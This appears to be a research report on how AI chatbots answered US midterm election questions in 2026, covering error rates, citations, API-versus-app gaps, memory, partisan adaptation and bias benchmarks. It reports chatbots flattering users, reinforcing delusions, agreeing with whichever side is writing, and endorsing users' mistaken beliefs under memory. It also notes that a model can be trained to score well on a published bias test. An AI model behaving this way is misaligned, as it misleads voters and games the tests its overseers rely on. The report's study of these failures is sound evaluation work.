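ISD's five leading questions per state produced a similar result. The models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in only 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. A language model scored the answers, and analysts checked 5% of the scores by hand.

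The remaining answers were mostly ambiguous, which isn't always a fault. Five of the six models failed to refute a question about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina. One of ISD's two questions on this subject begins with a real case, the illegal harvesting in the state's 9th congressional district in 2018, which led officials to order a new election. The other is about how many elections harvesting might have influenced undetected, which nobody can know.

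Old myths are also the easiest for a chatbot to reject, because journalists and officials have published so many rebuttals. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots handled more recent claims well too. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. But a claim that is only hours or days old may have no rebuttal yet. On 20 October, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video.

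### Good sources and bad citations

The Brennan Center's results were much worse on details. A third of the answers contained a factual error, a third had broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these problems. A user who distrusts elections may click a link to check a chatbot's rebuttal, and a broken link won't reassure them. Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links led to pages at the Justice Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, often because the Trump administration had taken the pages down.

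ISD's results on sources look better. Government websites made up 60% of the citations in answers to ordinary voter questions, and civic nonprofits made up another 25%. Only Meta's model cited social media more than 1% of the time. But de la Fuente and colleagues sorted citations by type of website, which doesn't show that the cited pages support the chatbots' claims.

The websites a chatbot cited were also a poor guide to its accuracy. Government pages made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models. Forum AI gave Claude its highest average score for source quality but still found a false claim in 41% of Claude's answers. Whether a chatbot looks anything up does seem to matter. In ISD's test, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. The uncited answers probably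 came from models that hadn't searched the web, though search was available.

### Why the rates differ

The newest figures come from the study by Innovating for the Public Good, which was still under way before the election. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR report by McQue, gives the study's October results. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. This table leaves out slant and incomplete answers so each row is as close as possible to a plain error rate.

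| Test | Questions | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | Registration and election dates | 7% to 8% |
| States United, early 2026 | The same, plus mail voting, polling places, candidates and counting | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, many with recent changes | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% |
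| Brennan Center, February to August 2026 | Conspiracy theories about elections | About 33% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Election news and politics | About 36% |

Error rates rise as the questions get broader, partly because open-ended subjects are harder and partly because the answers are longer. All these tests count an answer as wrong if it contains a single error. If a chatbot gets 98% of its individual statements right, a four-statement reply about a registration deadline has about an 8% chance of including a mistake, while a 20-statement reply about voter fraud has a 33% chance. The chatbot's error rate would be about four times higher in the second test, even though its individual statements were equally accurate in both.

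The averages also depend on which chatbots were tested. ChatGPT gave an incomplete or wrong answer to 11% of ISD's English questions, made a factual error in 9% of Forum AI's test and was wrong or outdated on about 10% of the voting questions in October. Claude's figures were 36%, 41% and about 33%. The tests measure slightly different things, but ChatGPT did much better than Claude in all three, so a voter's choice of chatbot probably matters more than the overall averages suggest.

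Claude's figures may not match what its users saw. An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off in the October test because the researchers ran part of it through an API. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. ISD's researchers acknowledge that their own test has the same limitation.

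Changing model versions make it hard to compare accuracy over time. ISD tested the free default models of mid-June, and its researchers note that their results may not fully reflect OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies voting information. The October test used different questions and included products that ISD had left out, such as Microsoft's Copilot, which was wrong or outdated on about a quarter of the voting questions. So although the October rate is slightly higher than ISD's English rate, chatbots didn't necessarily get worse over the summer. Researchers tracking accuracy over time would also have to update the answer key whenever a state changed its rules.

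## Do scripted questions show what real voters see?

Scripted questions show only part of what real voters see. They can reveal whether a chatbot's answers differ between dates, models or types of user, but they are a poor guide to what a particular voter read, because that voter may have worded the question differently, asked several more questions or used an app that remembered earlier chats.

Metaxa and Engler nevertheless argue that researchers should put the same scripted questions to chatbots daily or weekly over long periods, much as social scientists follow the same families or workers for years. They consider one-off audits inadequate because chatbots are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized.

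### Four properties of chatbots

**Dynamic** means that answers keep changing because of chance, new web pages or developers' unannounced adjustments. Researchers have to ask often enough to catch a change, and repeat each prompt enough times to distinguish it from random variation. Metaxa and Engler recommend 15 to 25 repeats.

**Ephemeral** means that answers leave no public record. Researchers can't recover them later, so they have to guess in advance which questions will matter.

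An **embedded** model runs inside other software, such as filters that screen prompts and answers. Researchers who query only the model miss the effects of that software. A model on a phone may also be smaller than one in a data center.

**Personalized** answers depend on what the chatbot has stored about the user. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature in 2024, and most of its large competitors followed. Scripted questions sent without a user history get the answers a new user would get.

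Asking the same questions every week helps with the first two properties but not the other two. A script that uses the API misses the app's filters and the user's stored memories every time it runs. AI Watchman, the tracker that Dai and colleagues built in Metaxa's group, has this limitation. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how much it matters.

### The API and the app

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the app, within seconds of each other. They turned off memory and excluded web search as far as they could. Across nine tests, the apps scored an average of 3.4 percentage points lower than the APIs.

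Some gaps were much larger. One test presents a personal dispute from each side in turn and counts how often the model agrees with whoever is writing. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse in the app than through the API, agreeing with both sides far more often. A party steer also tests whether a chatbot adapts to its user, so a tracker that uses the API could underestimate how much chatbots do this.

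Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding the app's hidden instructions to their API prompts, using versions that people had published online. The API's answers became about as variable as the app's, but the gap in accuracy barely changed. The researchers couldn't confirm that the app and the API were running exactly the same model, so a difference between models may explain part of the gap.

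A fixed correction wouldn't work either, because the gap between the API and the app can differ in direction from one model to another. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play users with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. ChatGPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app.

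A gap between API and website answers can also appear from one test to the next. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In a later round, it still scored 75 through the API, but its web scores had fallen to near zero. A tracker using only the API would have missed this change in the answers website users got.

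Chatbot answers obtained by different routes, such as an app and an API, differ more in their sources than in their substance. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's app with OpenAI's API, running each prompt three times with web search on. Only 4% of the pages cited for a prompt appeared in both sets of answers. Chance accounts for much of that difference. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) put 50 health questions to ChatGPT and found that two answers from the same route shared only 17% to 18% of their cited pages, compared with 11% for answers from different routes.

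The medical content in Pu and colleagues' study was much more stable. With GPT-5.4, the diagnoses, tests and other medical concepts in two answers overlapped by 62% when both answers came through the same route and by 59% when they came through different routes. If election answers follow the same pattern, a tracker that uses the API would capture the content of ChatGPT's answers fairly well but would poorly record the sources users see. The Observatory tracks sources, so it matters whether the team uses the apps, and MIT hasn't said whether it does.

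Using the API instead of the website can also change how strongly a model responds to a prompt. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (Schatto-Eckrodt et al., 2025) compared the news sources ChatGPT gave through each. Asking for a wider range of sources raised the number of sites by a factor of 1.4 through the API and 1.9 on the web, The Decoder reported. A party steer might likewise have a larger effect in an app, though none of these studies tested that.

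### What a chatbot remembers

The answers chatbots give real users vary far more than the answers they give through an API. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. When the prompt asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers but 35% of the answers real users received.

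None of the prompts concerned politics, and developers have since replaced the models. The real users also had both an app and a personal history, so memory may explain only part of the difference. The Algorithms+Elections Project avoided this problem by turning memory on and off in the same accounts.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo also tried to imitate real users through the API. Of their three methods, giving the model a written profile of the user produced the most varied answers, often more varied than those real users received. A statement such as "I am a Republican" is a very short profile, so scripted questions that include one won't necessarily understate how much answers vary among voters.

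The main worry for election answers is that memory makes a chatbot more agreeable. *PersistBench* (2026) calls it "memory-induced sycophancy" when a stored belief, such as a political stance, pulls what should be a neutral answer toward the user's view. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems and found that the models went along with users' mistaken beliefs more often when they used a memory system than when they read the earlier conversations. Extracting notes from those conversations made the problem substantially worse, so pasting an old chat into an API prompt wouldn't reproduce the effect.

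Creating realistic memories for test accounts is difficult. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, repeated a set of political statements to ChatGPT ten times, and it stored none of them. ChatGPT saved a note about one account's support for abortion rights only after eight messages of discussion, and it saved none for another account after 11 messages in favor of gun rights. A tracker would have to repeat this work for every type of user, then stop its own questions from adding new memories.

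A script without memory avoids that contamination and comes reasonably close to what people see when they are logged out or have turned memory off.

### Who the user is, and where

Few people state their party before asking a chatbot a question, but the chatbot can infer it from their other views. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave their ChatGPT accounts views on guns, abortion, vaccines and diversity programs without naming a party, then asked eight questions about other subjects. ChatGPT's answers used words such as "economy" and "local" more often for the account with typically Republican views, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the one with typically Democratic views. This small study of GPT-4o shows that such inference can happen, but not how common it is.

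Tests that only state a user's identity could give the wrong impression of which models adapt most to users. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models news scenarios about policy disputes. In one condition, the prompt described the user as a member of a political group. In another, the user argued for one side without revealing any identity. A panel of AI judges scored each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

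All 13 models moved toward the views they would predict for the user's group. But the models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). Llama 3.3 70B's answers to left-wing and right-wing users were 4.6 points apart when it was given only their group and 10.3 points apart when it was given only their opinions. Kimi K2.5's answers were 15.8 points apart when it was given only the group, but they moved slightly away from users' stated opinions.

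Fu and colleagues described each group in a paragraph, which is a stronger cue than "I am a Republican", and they didn't test the models behind the best-known chatbots. Even so, a chatbot that passes the Observatory's party test could slant its answer to suit a voter who complains about taxes for three sentences before asking about a candidate.

Using fixed party labels in scripted questions makes the cause of any difference in the answers clear. Two real voters differ in vocabulary, education, mood and much else besides party, so a researcher who found a gap between the answers a chatbot gave them couldn't tell which of these caused it. A tracker could add scripted opinions alongside the party labels, and the cause would still be clear.

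Location is less well studied. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent all their prompts from one network, and none of the other studies described here reports how answers vary from place to place. This is a serious gap for the midterms because the correct answer often depends on the state. If researchers in Massachusetts type "I live in Ohio" into an app, the prompt places them in Ohio but their internet connection may place them in Massachusetts, and the chatbot's search might use either location. Researchers could check by sending the same prompt from networks in both states. Stating the location in the prompt does give every chatbot the same information, however good it is at working out where users are.

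### What people ask, and for how long

*LLM Civic Discourse* argues that automated monitoring has to mirror real conversations to produce meaningful results. The largest relevant record is in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, where Zu (2026) analyzed 4.3 million conversations from three public collections dating from 2023 to 2025. Across the three, 64.7% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, about a quarter asked for help with writing or a document, and only 9.4% expressed an opinion or made an argument.

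This somewhat supports the Observatory's approach, since its published example requests information about the debate over tech regulation. It offers less support for the 2024 study, because the largest group of questions there asked models to predict exit polls.

Elections make up a very small part of Zu's data. In WildChat, a collection of 3.2 million ChatGPT conversations, 3.3% were political and 4.8% of those concerned elections or voting, or about 5,000 conversations worldwide. The people in Zu's data had either agreed to release their chats, used a site for comparing models or shared a link, so they aren't a representative sample of voters. The data also end a year before the midterms.

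Users clearly stated their own position in only 8.2% of WildChat's political conversations. The plain question, with nothing added about the user, may therefore be the closest match to what many people type when the chatbot has no stored memories about them.

Political conversations also tend to be longer. In WildChat, politics came up in 2.6% of conversations with a single user message and 12.4% of those with 11 or more. Some of this difference arises because Zu counted a conversation as political if any message was, and longer conversations contain more messages that could be. Still, a script that asks only one question misses the later answers a voter would read in a longer conversation.

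Those later answers can differ from the first. In Kirgis and colleagues' 20-turn conversations, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to outside help at similar rates overall, but at different points in the conversation. But longer pressure doesn't always change the substance of the answers. Chatbots continued to dispute election fraud theories when the Brennan Center's researchers kept pressing them.

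Long scripted conversations are harder to compare because a natural second question depends on the first answer. After a few turns, the Republican and the Democrat are no longer asking the same things. Researchers could add one fixed follow-up, such as "What is the strongest argument on the other side?", without losing much control. A single question at least captures the first answer, which everyone who asks the question gets.

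### Which comparisons survive

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* defends a fixed survey because it allows "clean counterfactuals", pairs of answers where the researchers changed only one thing. Real conversations almost never produce such pairs. If a Republican asks about inflation in September and a Democrat asks about abortion in October, the answers they get can't show how the chatbot treats the two parties.

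An unrealistic script can still measure a difference correctly. Suppose a chatbot's refusal rate is 10 percentage points higher in its app than through the API, whoever is asking. An API tracker would understate both parties' refusal rates by 10 points but still get the gap between them right. The measured gap would be wrong if the app changed the effect of the steer, as it seems to have changed the effect of asking ChatGPT for more varied sources.

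Comparisons between chatbots are harder to defend. Wang, Baumann and colleagues ranked seven systems on each test, once by API score and once by app score. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. Comparing API answers over time is also risky, as the Grok example shows. The safest comparison is between two types of user on the same day, with the same chatbot and question. Researchers could then check the result with a smaller group of volunteers using their own accounts.

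### Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose a chatbot refuses a question 12 times out of 20 when the user is a Republican and 9 times out of 20 when the user is a Democrat. The refusal rates are 60% and 45%, a gap of 15 percentage points. To judge whether this means anything, researchers compare the gap with its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces:

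$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs. With 20 runs each, the standard error is 15.6 points, about the same as the gap. Even if the chatbot treated the parties identically, a gap of 15 points or more would appear in about four out of ten such tests. Researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors.

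| Runs per user type | Refusals | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 and 9 | 15 points | 15.6 points | 1.0 |
| 100 | 60 and 45 | 15 points | 7.0 points | 2.1 |
| 500 | 300 and 225 | 15 points | 3.1 points | 4.8 |

With 500 runs each and the same rates, chance would produce a gap this large only about twice in a million tests. Metaxa and Engler's 15 to 25 repeats can reveal very large differences, but with 20 runs each, two rates near 50% have to differ by more than about 30 points to pass two standard errors. More runs give a more precise answer only to the question the researchers asked, so 500 answers about abortion can't show how the chatbot treats the parties on immigration.

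Written answers need a different test because any two are unlikely to match exactly. Encarnación and colleagues compared answers from the same route, either the API or the app, with each other and then with answers from the other route. On one set of questions without web search, two API answers picked different options 9% of the time, two app answers 10%, and an API answer and an app answer 13%. Only the extra three or four percentage points suggest that the route affected the answers.

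The same method can test whether a user's party affects the answers. Answers to a Republican and a Democrat would have to differ more than two answers to members of the same party do, so researchers need to run every prompt at least twice. They need the repeat runs even with a model's randomness set to zero, because answers in the 2024 study still varied at that setting.

### Why some striking gaps are luck

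Every extra question, steer, model and date multiplies the number of comparisons. Suppose a dashboard contains 5,000 comparisons between Republicans and Democrats, with 20 runs for each party, and every chatbot has a 50% chance of refusing on each run, whichever party it is asked about. About 11 of the comparisons would show a gap of 50 percentage points or more by chance, such as 15 refusals for one party and 5 for the other, and a screenshot of any of them would look like strong evidence of bias.

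The Observatory's interface appears to show only one run per party. With one run each, half of the pairs would contain a refusal for one party and an answer for the other. This supports the team's caution in September.

The strictest common remedy is to divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 5,000 comparisons, a result would count as significant only if chance would produce it less than once in 100,000 tests. The 15-point gap with 500 runs would meet that threshold, but many smaller real differences would not.

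Wang, Baumann and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, for their 63 comparisons between apps and APIs. They ranked the results from smallest to largest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. They then compared each p-value with a threshold that starts at 5% divided by 63 and rises by that amount with each rank, and accepted every result up to the last one below its threshold. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be flukes. In their test of how consistently the systems answered, 16 of the 63 differences passed.

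Researchers can also use one part of the data to find a gap and another part to test it. If a gap stands out in the Observatory's September answers, they can write down the question, chatbot and steers, then check only that comparison in the October answers. A gap that arose by chance will usually shrink or disappear. If the gap persists, the chatbot probably treats the two prompts differently, unless a fault in the tracker's software caused the gap.

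## Should a chatbot answer Republicans and Democrats alike?

A chatbot should give Republicans and Democrats the same facts, but it can reasonably give them different advice if they have said they want different things. Differences of emphasis, the main kind researchers found in 2024, are harder to judge. The Observatory can record all of these differences, but calling one a fault requires a standard, and the companies that make the chatbots don't share one.

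### Facts, emphasis and advice

Most facts about an election don't depend on the voter's party. If a Republican and a Democrat ask when their shared polling place closes and only the Republican gets the right time, the chatbot has made a mistake. There are a few exceptions, such as in Pennsylvania's closed primaries. Only a party's registered voters can vote in its contest, so the right answer to "Who can I vote for in the primary?" depends on the user's registration.

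Differences in emphasis are harder to judge. Suppose a county is voting on a sales tax to pay for schools, and a chatbot starts by telling a Republican what the tax would cost a typical household, but starts by telling a Democrat how many teachers it would pay for. If both answers contain both facts, the difference is probably harmless. If the Republican's answer never mentions the teachers, as happened with some proposals in the 2024 study's healthcare answers, the user has no way of noticing the gap. A workable rule is that each user's answer should include everything important in the other's. The order can then differ, though the rule doesn't settle how much space each fact deserves.

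When people ask a chatbot which party to vote for, identical answers can be a fault, because a model that recommended the same party to voters with different views would be useless. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) uses a survey of 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. They gave their positions on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change on an 11-point scale, and said how much each issue mattered to them. The paper examines which party a model recommends when given this information.

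A user's party is much weaker evidence of what they want than their stated priorities. Fu and colleagues found that models shifted their answers toward the views they would predict for a user's group, but plenty of Republicans disagree with their party about something. Researchers could test for this by keeping a user's stated priorities fixed and changing only the party. If the recommended candidate changes, the chatbot is responding to the party label. That change may be defensible, because some voters care more about which party controls the Senate than about any single issue, but the chatbot could ask whether the user is one of them instead of guessing.

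This matters most in contests that voters know little about. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to want Claude's help deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Ballot measures and many judicial races have no party labels, so these voters have little to check the advice against.

### What the developers promise

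Anthropic's standard is "even-handedness", which means treating opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. When asked, it should make the best case for most viewpoints in terms their supporters would recognize. During training, Anthropic rewards answers that fit these principles, which it also repeats in Claude's hidden instructions. The principles apply to Anthropic's own apps, but businesses that use Claude through the API can configure it to reflect their own values.

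In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI commits to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control", and says that the model shouldn't conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge a user. A chatbot can be even-handed without being objective, for example if it writes an equally misleading essay for each party.

Metaxa and Engler, citing an analysis by The Washington Post, write that Google restricted Gemini's answers about the 2024 elections in the US and India, and more recently has given both sides of political questions. They also quote Meta's Llama team, which wants its models to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Elon Musk has promoted xAI's Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, a claim more about accuracy than balance.

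None of these statements amounts to a promise that a Republican and a Democrat will get the same answer.

### How Anthropic tests for even-handedness

Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts with the same kind of request written from opposite political positions. For example, one prompt might be a request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other a request to argue for the Republicans'. The 2025 version had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks included essays, stories, jokes and reviews of evidence. Another language model judges whether the two answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. Three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grading model also records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges opposing views.

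| Anthropic's report | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

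The April scores come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, reports in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that the October score appeared in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 makes the more modest claim that the model is slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

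The gaps between the top four models in 2025 mean very little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded pairs of answers, and when GPT-5 graded some of the same pairs, the two disagreed about even-handedness on 8% of them. Human graders in a similar exercise disagreed on 15%. Claude's and GPT-5's scores differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

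The models also ran under different conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama had their usual hidden instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the results, so GPT-5's 89% isn't a score for ChatGPT.

The Stochastic Parrot found no pair count, grader or margin of error reported for the 99% score, and ran its own test with 36 pairs. A judge model from outside Anthropic rated two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. This is reassuring but doesn't confirm the 99% score, because a model that was even-handed on only 92% of such pairs would still pass all 36 about one time in 20. In repeat runs, the site found stronger evidence of uneven answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, for which it retested only one pair. Anthropic has published its prompts, so other people can repeat the test, but any developer can also train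 a model to do well on it.

The bigger limitation for this question is that the test compares how well a model serves opposing requests, so a chatbot that wrote every user a polished argument for their own side could get a perfect score. The separate measure of how often a model acknowledges opposing views would catch some of this. In 2025, Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, though many of the prompts explicitly asked for a one-sided piece.

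### How OpenAI tests for objectivity

OpenAI described its own test in October 2025. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and the prompts on each topic range from strongly liberal wording through neutral to strongly conservative. A grader model looks for five faults in each answer:

- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
- amplifying the user's charged language
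- dismissing the user's view
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) also reports that GPT-5 did better than any earlier OpenAI model. Strongly worded liberal prompts made the models less objective than strongly worded conservative prompts did. OpenAI's election page, updated in October 2026, mentions the evaluation but gives no scores for newer models.

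OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all answers, including those on nonpolitical topics such as recipes. Anthropic found that 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues. If ChatGPT's traffic is similar, the rate among political answers could be nearly 0.2%. That is still low, but the rate depends on what the grader counts as bias.

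OpenAI's test checks whether a model amplifies the user's language, so it comes closer than Anthropic's to testing whether a chatbot tells people what they want to hear. But in both tests, the wording of the request changes along with its politics. The Observatory's steers isolate the effect of party better because a Republican and a Democrat send the same question.

### The same answer, or an adapted one?

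The main argument for giving everyone the same answer is that people can check it. If a journalist finds a mistake, the mistake affects everyone, and so does the correction. Supporters of each party can also see what the other side is reading. But identical answers can still be slanted, and they can't stay identical after the first reply, when users start to ask different things.

Others see adaptation as part of being helpful. Somebody who writes "I'm a Republican and I don't see why I'd support this bill" wants a reply that addresses their reasons, which a standard list of pros and cons wouldn't do. The 2024 researchers, whom Kulp quotes, describe a trade-off between responding helpfully to users and staying neutral about the election. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a user would approve of the change if they could see both versions. They would probably approve of simpler words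 or an example from their own job, but might well object if the chatbot had left out an argument because of their party.

As a compromise, Sarah Cen, who led the 2024 study, suggested to Kulp that a chatbot could start with a fairly generic answer and add detail as the conversation continues, since there is "value in allowing for frictions and slowing things down". Everyone would then get the same first answer, and later differences would come from what users chose to ask for. But some people won't read past the first reply, and others won't know what to ask next. A chatbot with memory would also have to ignore what it has stored about the user until the user brings it up.

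For questions about issues and candidates, this seems the best option. It keeps most of the benefits of a shared answer while still letting the chatbot adapt, and the Observatory's method suits it well. If a developer adopted it, the chatbot's first answers to a Republican and a Democrat should differ no more than two answers to the same person.

Developers can also have the chatbot refer users to other sources. When users ask about registration, polling places or election dates, Claude shows a banner that sends them to TurboVote, a service from the nonprofit Democracy Works. ChatGPT displays Democracy Works' information inside its answers, with links to official sources, and OpenAI added live vote counts from The Associated Press for after the polls close. This makes sense for voting rules, where an official answer exists and chatbots still make mistakes. But election offices don't explain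 what candidates would do about abortion or taxes, so a chatbot that only refers people to them leaves those questions unanswered. A chatbot can also treat the parties unequally by refusing one party's questions more often than the other's.

### Can neutrality make answers less accurate?

Metaxa and Engler argue that treating both sides' claims alike may not serve the public, because they consider misinformation more widespread in right-leaning political discussion. They also cite research in which training models to be truthful gave them a left-leaning bias, which suggests that removing the bias could make the models less truthful.

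In Anthropic's test, equal treatment could conflict with accuracy. The grader checks whether both answers give similarly strong evidence. Suppose one user asks for the evidence that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election and another asks for the evidence that it didn't. An accurate chatbot will have far stronger evidence for the second user, so a grader that applied the criterion literally would give it a lower score.

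Developers can reply that even-handedness was never meant to apply to settled facts. Anthropic lists factual accuracy as a separate requirement and calls for multiple perspectives only where consensus is lacking. The Brennan Center's tests support this reply. Every chatbot rejected every fraud theory, often while sympathizing with the user, which suggests that a chatbot can respect both sides without compromising on facts.

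The finding about truthfulness training also supports Metaxa and Engler less than it first appears to. Training a model on true statements may make it favor the left on questions of value, such as how large the government should be. If so, a developer might be able to remove that effect without making any factual answer less accurate, though nobody has shown that this is always possible.

A harder objection is that somebody has to decide which facts are settled. A conservative who thinks experts lean left won't accept expert consensus as a neutral test, and Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Neutrality and accuracy therefore do conflict, but mostly over claims that one party's supporters dispute despite the evidence.

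### What the federal government asks for

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." Truth-seeking means that models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma.

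In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to put both principles into their contracts for language models, and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies must also get basic documentation from the seller and give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

These rules apply to government purchases, not to chatbots' answers to voters. They don't require identical answers either. The order allows judgments that a user prompts for, so a more conservative answer to someone who writes "I am a Republican" would arguably comply.

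The order may still influence the public apps, because developers sell related models to both markets. Fortune (2025) judged that Anthropic's work on neutrality went well beyond ordinary marketing. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* is more critical, citing a line in Claude's training about respecting traditional values as a sign that Anthropic is adjusting Claude to current political demands. But the line also mentions progressive viewpoints, and Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, before the order and Trump's return to office.

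### Polistemics: testing for more than neutrality

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, argue that a chatbot can undermine a voter's judgment even if it favors no party. It might misreport a party's position, sway the reader through tone, or sound more certain than the evidence allows. Their benchmark therefore scores faithfulness to the evidence, impartiality, and calibration (whether the model's confidence matches the evidence).

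The researchers took the positions of seven German and eight Dutch parties in the 2025 national elections from the *Wahl-O-Mat* and *StemWijzer*, popular online voting guides in Germany and the Netherlands. In each prompt, they asked for one party's position on one issue and included a short passage explaining it. In five altered versions, they removed the passage, made it vague, added a contradictory passage from a rival party, buried it among irrelevant text, or swapped in an opposing party's position.

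Three smaller language models then answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it praised the party's stance, and the majority answer counted. The researchers averaged the three trait scores for each version of the evidence, then combined the versions with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven performance. For example, scores of 100% and 64% combine to 80%, while their ordinary average is 82%.

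In the German test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.8% overall, GPT-5.4 scored 91.3% and the Chinese model Qwen3.6 Flash scored 86.6%. With a clear passage the models averaged 97%, and irrelevant text or an opposing party's position made almost no difference. The average fell to 86% with no passage, 85% with a vague one and 80% with contradictory ones. When passages contradicted each other, GPT and Qwen often followed whichever came first.

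When given no passage, GPT always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen usually said that the evidence was missing but often answered from memory anyway. Those answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. Peters and colleagues count even the correct ones as failures because the model had no evidence in front of it to support them. They also warn that parties can change their positions after a model's training ends. Both concerns are reasonable, but many voters would prefer a correct answer with a warning to no answer.

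Impartiality was the models' best trait, at 98%. When they fell short, it was mainly by softening the parties' language, particularly that of the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke. When the researchers replaced the party names with labels such as "Party A", the AfD's scores improved most, which suggests that the models were reacting partly to the name. In the Dutch test, the three models finished in the same order, with higher scores and smaller gaps between parties, but removing the names had no such effect. The softening is also hard to interpret because the researchers first had a language model standardize the passages, which made them longer and more intense, so a milder answer may sometimes have been closer to what the party originally wrote.

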